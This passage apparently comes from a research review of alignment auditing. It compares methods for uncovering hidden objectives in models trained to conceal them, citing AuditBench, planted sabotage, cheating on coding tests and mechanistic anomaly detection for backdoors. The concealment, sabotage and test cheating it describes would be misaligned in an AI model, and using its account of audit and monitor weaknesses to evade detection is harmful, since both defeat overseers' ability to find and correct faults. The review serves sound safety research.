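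Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they trained the model to conceal its objective, simple questioning methods no longer revealed it. But one feature was active when the model exploited many different flaws, such as by adding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They ran no audit with the replica, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the objective. The feature would also need more testing before it could be used as a monitor, because it responds to chemistry and other technical text as well, and it may accompany the behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

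AuditBench gives the broadest comparison. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, made ten guesses about the behaviour after each audit and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 52–58%.

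Tools that examine the model's internals did less well. They raised average success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on those with the strongest training against confession. Adding a sparse autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of correct audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, although three other tools reached 14 or 15. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder revealed features for programming competitions, but the investigator failed to connect them to the cheating. A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.

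None of the 13 configurations used circuit discovery. A circuit search needs a known behaviour, prompts that produce it and a score to measure it, and someone looking for a hidden behaviour has none of these. Circuits could be useful later, when the auditor has to disable the behaviour or check whether a repair worked. But these audits ended once someone had identified the behaviour, so they provide no evidence about whether a minimal or an all-relevant circuit is more useful to an auditor. To test that, researchers could plant a behaviour with two separate routes in a model, give some auditors a minimal circuit and others the all-relevant set, and compare how well the two groups disable the behaviour.

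Successful audits also don't show whether a model has further problems. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asks, "Did our audit catch everything?" Planting behaviours in a model helps estimate how many an audit misses. One of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten, which suggests a substantial miss rate for behaviours of that kind. In a later test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes only a small and recognisable part of a model's internal representations.

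### Detecting an unfamiliar mechanism

An auditor could also look for signs that a model is working in an unusual way, without first listing its routes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as mechanistic anomaly detection. A monitor learns what the model's internal activity looks like on trusted inputs and raises an alarm when an output seems to have an abnormal cause. It might detect T the first time someone used the rare phrase, even if no auditor had seen T active.

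It would have different weaknesses from a monitor built on a blocking set. It might raise a false alarm if B took over from A on an ordinary prompt. It would also miss an unwanted behaviour that used S and A in their normal way, because that behaviour would look familiar. The method also depends on recognising mechanisms, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that current feature-extraction tools identify which features are active, not which mechanisms are.

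Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many anomaly detectors on models trained to behave unusually. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors may already be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

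*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a newer method that measures how well a set of trusted examples can account for a given output. If they can't, the output may come from an abnormal mechanism. The method doesn't examine activations, which a model's developer could disguise. The researchers tested it on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger activates. Across seven kinds of attack on image models and four data sets, it scored an average of 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors. The method doesn't require a circuit of either kind, so it can alert an auditor to an unknown route but can't identify which components to remove.
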